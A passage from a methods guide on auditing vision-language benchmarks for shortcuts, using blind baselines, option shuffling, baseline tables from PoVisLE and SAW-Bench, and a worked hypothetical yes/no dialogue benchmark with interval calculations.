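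### Taking away the question instead of the image

Designers of multiple-choice questions should also check whether models can answer from the image and options without seeing the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* did this while writing the questions for PoVisLE, its Polish benchmark. It gave 11 models the image and options, and reviewed each question that more than about 60% of attempts got right. It then replaced implausible options, added more options, or made the question open-ended. In a separate check, it rewrote or removed questions that models could answer from the text alone.

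With the full input, the six best model configurations scored 45% to 66% on the finished benchmark's multiple-choice questions. Without the question, they still scored 40% to 56%, a loss of 5 to 17 points. Without the image, they scored 4% to 29%.

The chance level for these scores is misleading. PoVisLE presents each multiple-choice question several times with the options in different positions, and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time, so random guessing scores just 0.38%. But a model without the image that always picked the longest option would give the same answer every time and, with about four options per question, be right on roughly a quarter of them. The scores of up to 29% without the image are therefore hardly evidence of a shortcut, whereas the scores of 40% to 56% without the question are evidence of one.

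The models may have picked the option that matched the picture. If a photograph shows a famous castle and only one option names that castle, a model can answer without the question. Recognising the castle still takes vision, so a high score without the question is less damaging than a high score without the image. But it does make the benchmark a weak test of whether a model understood the question. Designers could make the question matter by including other things visible in the photograph among the wrong options.

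Shuffling the answer options also prevents shortcuts based on position. In one control experiment with questions about the volume of objects made of blocks, the correct answer was always the third of five options. Without the images, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%. On open-ended questions about the same kind of object, Gemma4-31B and two other models gave the same number for every question of a given type. This scored 51% on one type and 43% on another because those numbers were common correct answers.

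### Reporting the results

An audit is most useful when designers publish its results next to the models' scores. *SAW-Bench*, which asks multiple-choice questions about videos filmed with smart glasses, reports more baselines than most:

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2, question and options only | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with a written caption of the video | 31.3% |
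| GPT-5.2, with the video | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the video (best model) | 53.9% |
| People | 91.6% |

On SAW-Bench, the video raised GPT-5.2's score by about ten points, and a caption didn't help at all. However, the paper only prompted the text-only model and didn't train it. The benchmark's questions come from a fixed list and its videos follow 46 planned routes, so a text-only model trained on the test set might score higher.

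SAW-Bench's breakdown by task gives a random score of 56.2% for questions about whether an action is possible. Uniform guessing has an expected accuracy of at most 50% when every question has at least two options, so this figure probably comes from a single run of random guesses. Calculating chance levels from the number of options avoids this small error.

A dialogue benchmark needs more baselines, because the conversation history can also give answers away. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* compares models with and without the history, which measures how the history affects their answers. Measuring how well a model can do from the text alone requires a baseline with the history but no image.

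Suppose a new yes/no benchmark has 500 photographs, each with a dialogue of four questions. Of the 2,000 answers, 58% are "no" and 42% are "yes", but the share of "yes" answers is 58% for the final question in a dialogue and 37% for the others. The designers train the partial-input models by cross-validation, keeping all four questions from a dialogue in the same fold, and test people on 100 of the dialogues.

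| Predictor | Accuracy | 95% interval | Correct on "yes" items | Correct on "no" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | – | 50% | 50% |
| Always "no" | 58% | ±2.7 | 0% | 100% |
| "Yes" to the last question, otherwise "no" | 62% | ±2.7 | 35% | 82% |
| Image-only | 59% | ±2.7 | 16% | 90% |
| Question-only | 66% | ±2.6 | 47% | 80% |
| Question and history | 71% | ±2.5 | 57% | 81% |
| Question and image | 77% | ±2.3 | 70% | 82% |
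| Full model | 80% | ±2.2 | 76% | 83% |
| Full model with true object labels | 86% | ±1.9 | 85% | 87% |
| People (400 questions) | 92% | ±3.4 | 91% | 93% |

The intervals allow for the fact that answers within a dialogue are not independent. A photograph that is hard to make out can cause errors on all four questions. If the correlation between results in the same dialogue is 0.2, the intervals are wider than those for independent questions by a factor of

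√(1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 1.26

Designers who don't know this correlation can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole photographs at random and recalculating the score, as *Jako Tako or Fluent?* does.

The full model is 22 points better than always answering "no", but only nine points better than the model given just the question and history. Almost all of those nine points come from "yes" items, where accuracy rises from 57% to 76%. The history adds five points without the image and three with it. Supplying the true object labels adds another six points.

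To estimate the uncertainty in the nine-point lead, the designers should compare the two models question by question. Suppose the full model alone answers 400 questions correctly and the blind model alone answers 220. The difference of 180 questions is nine points, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points after the same adjustment for dialogues. The image therefore probably contributes between 6 and 12 points.

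The full model closes 43% of the gap between the strongest blind baseline and human performance (9 of 21 points), or 65% if the gap is measured from the constant answer (22 of 34 points). Because the designers tested people on only 400 questions, the 43% figure could be anywhere from 37% to 51%, even if the scores of the model and the blind baseline were exact.
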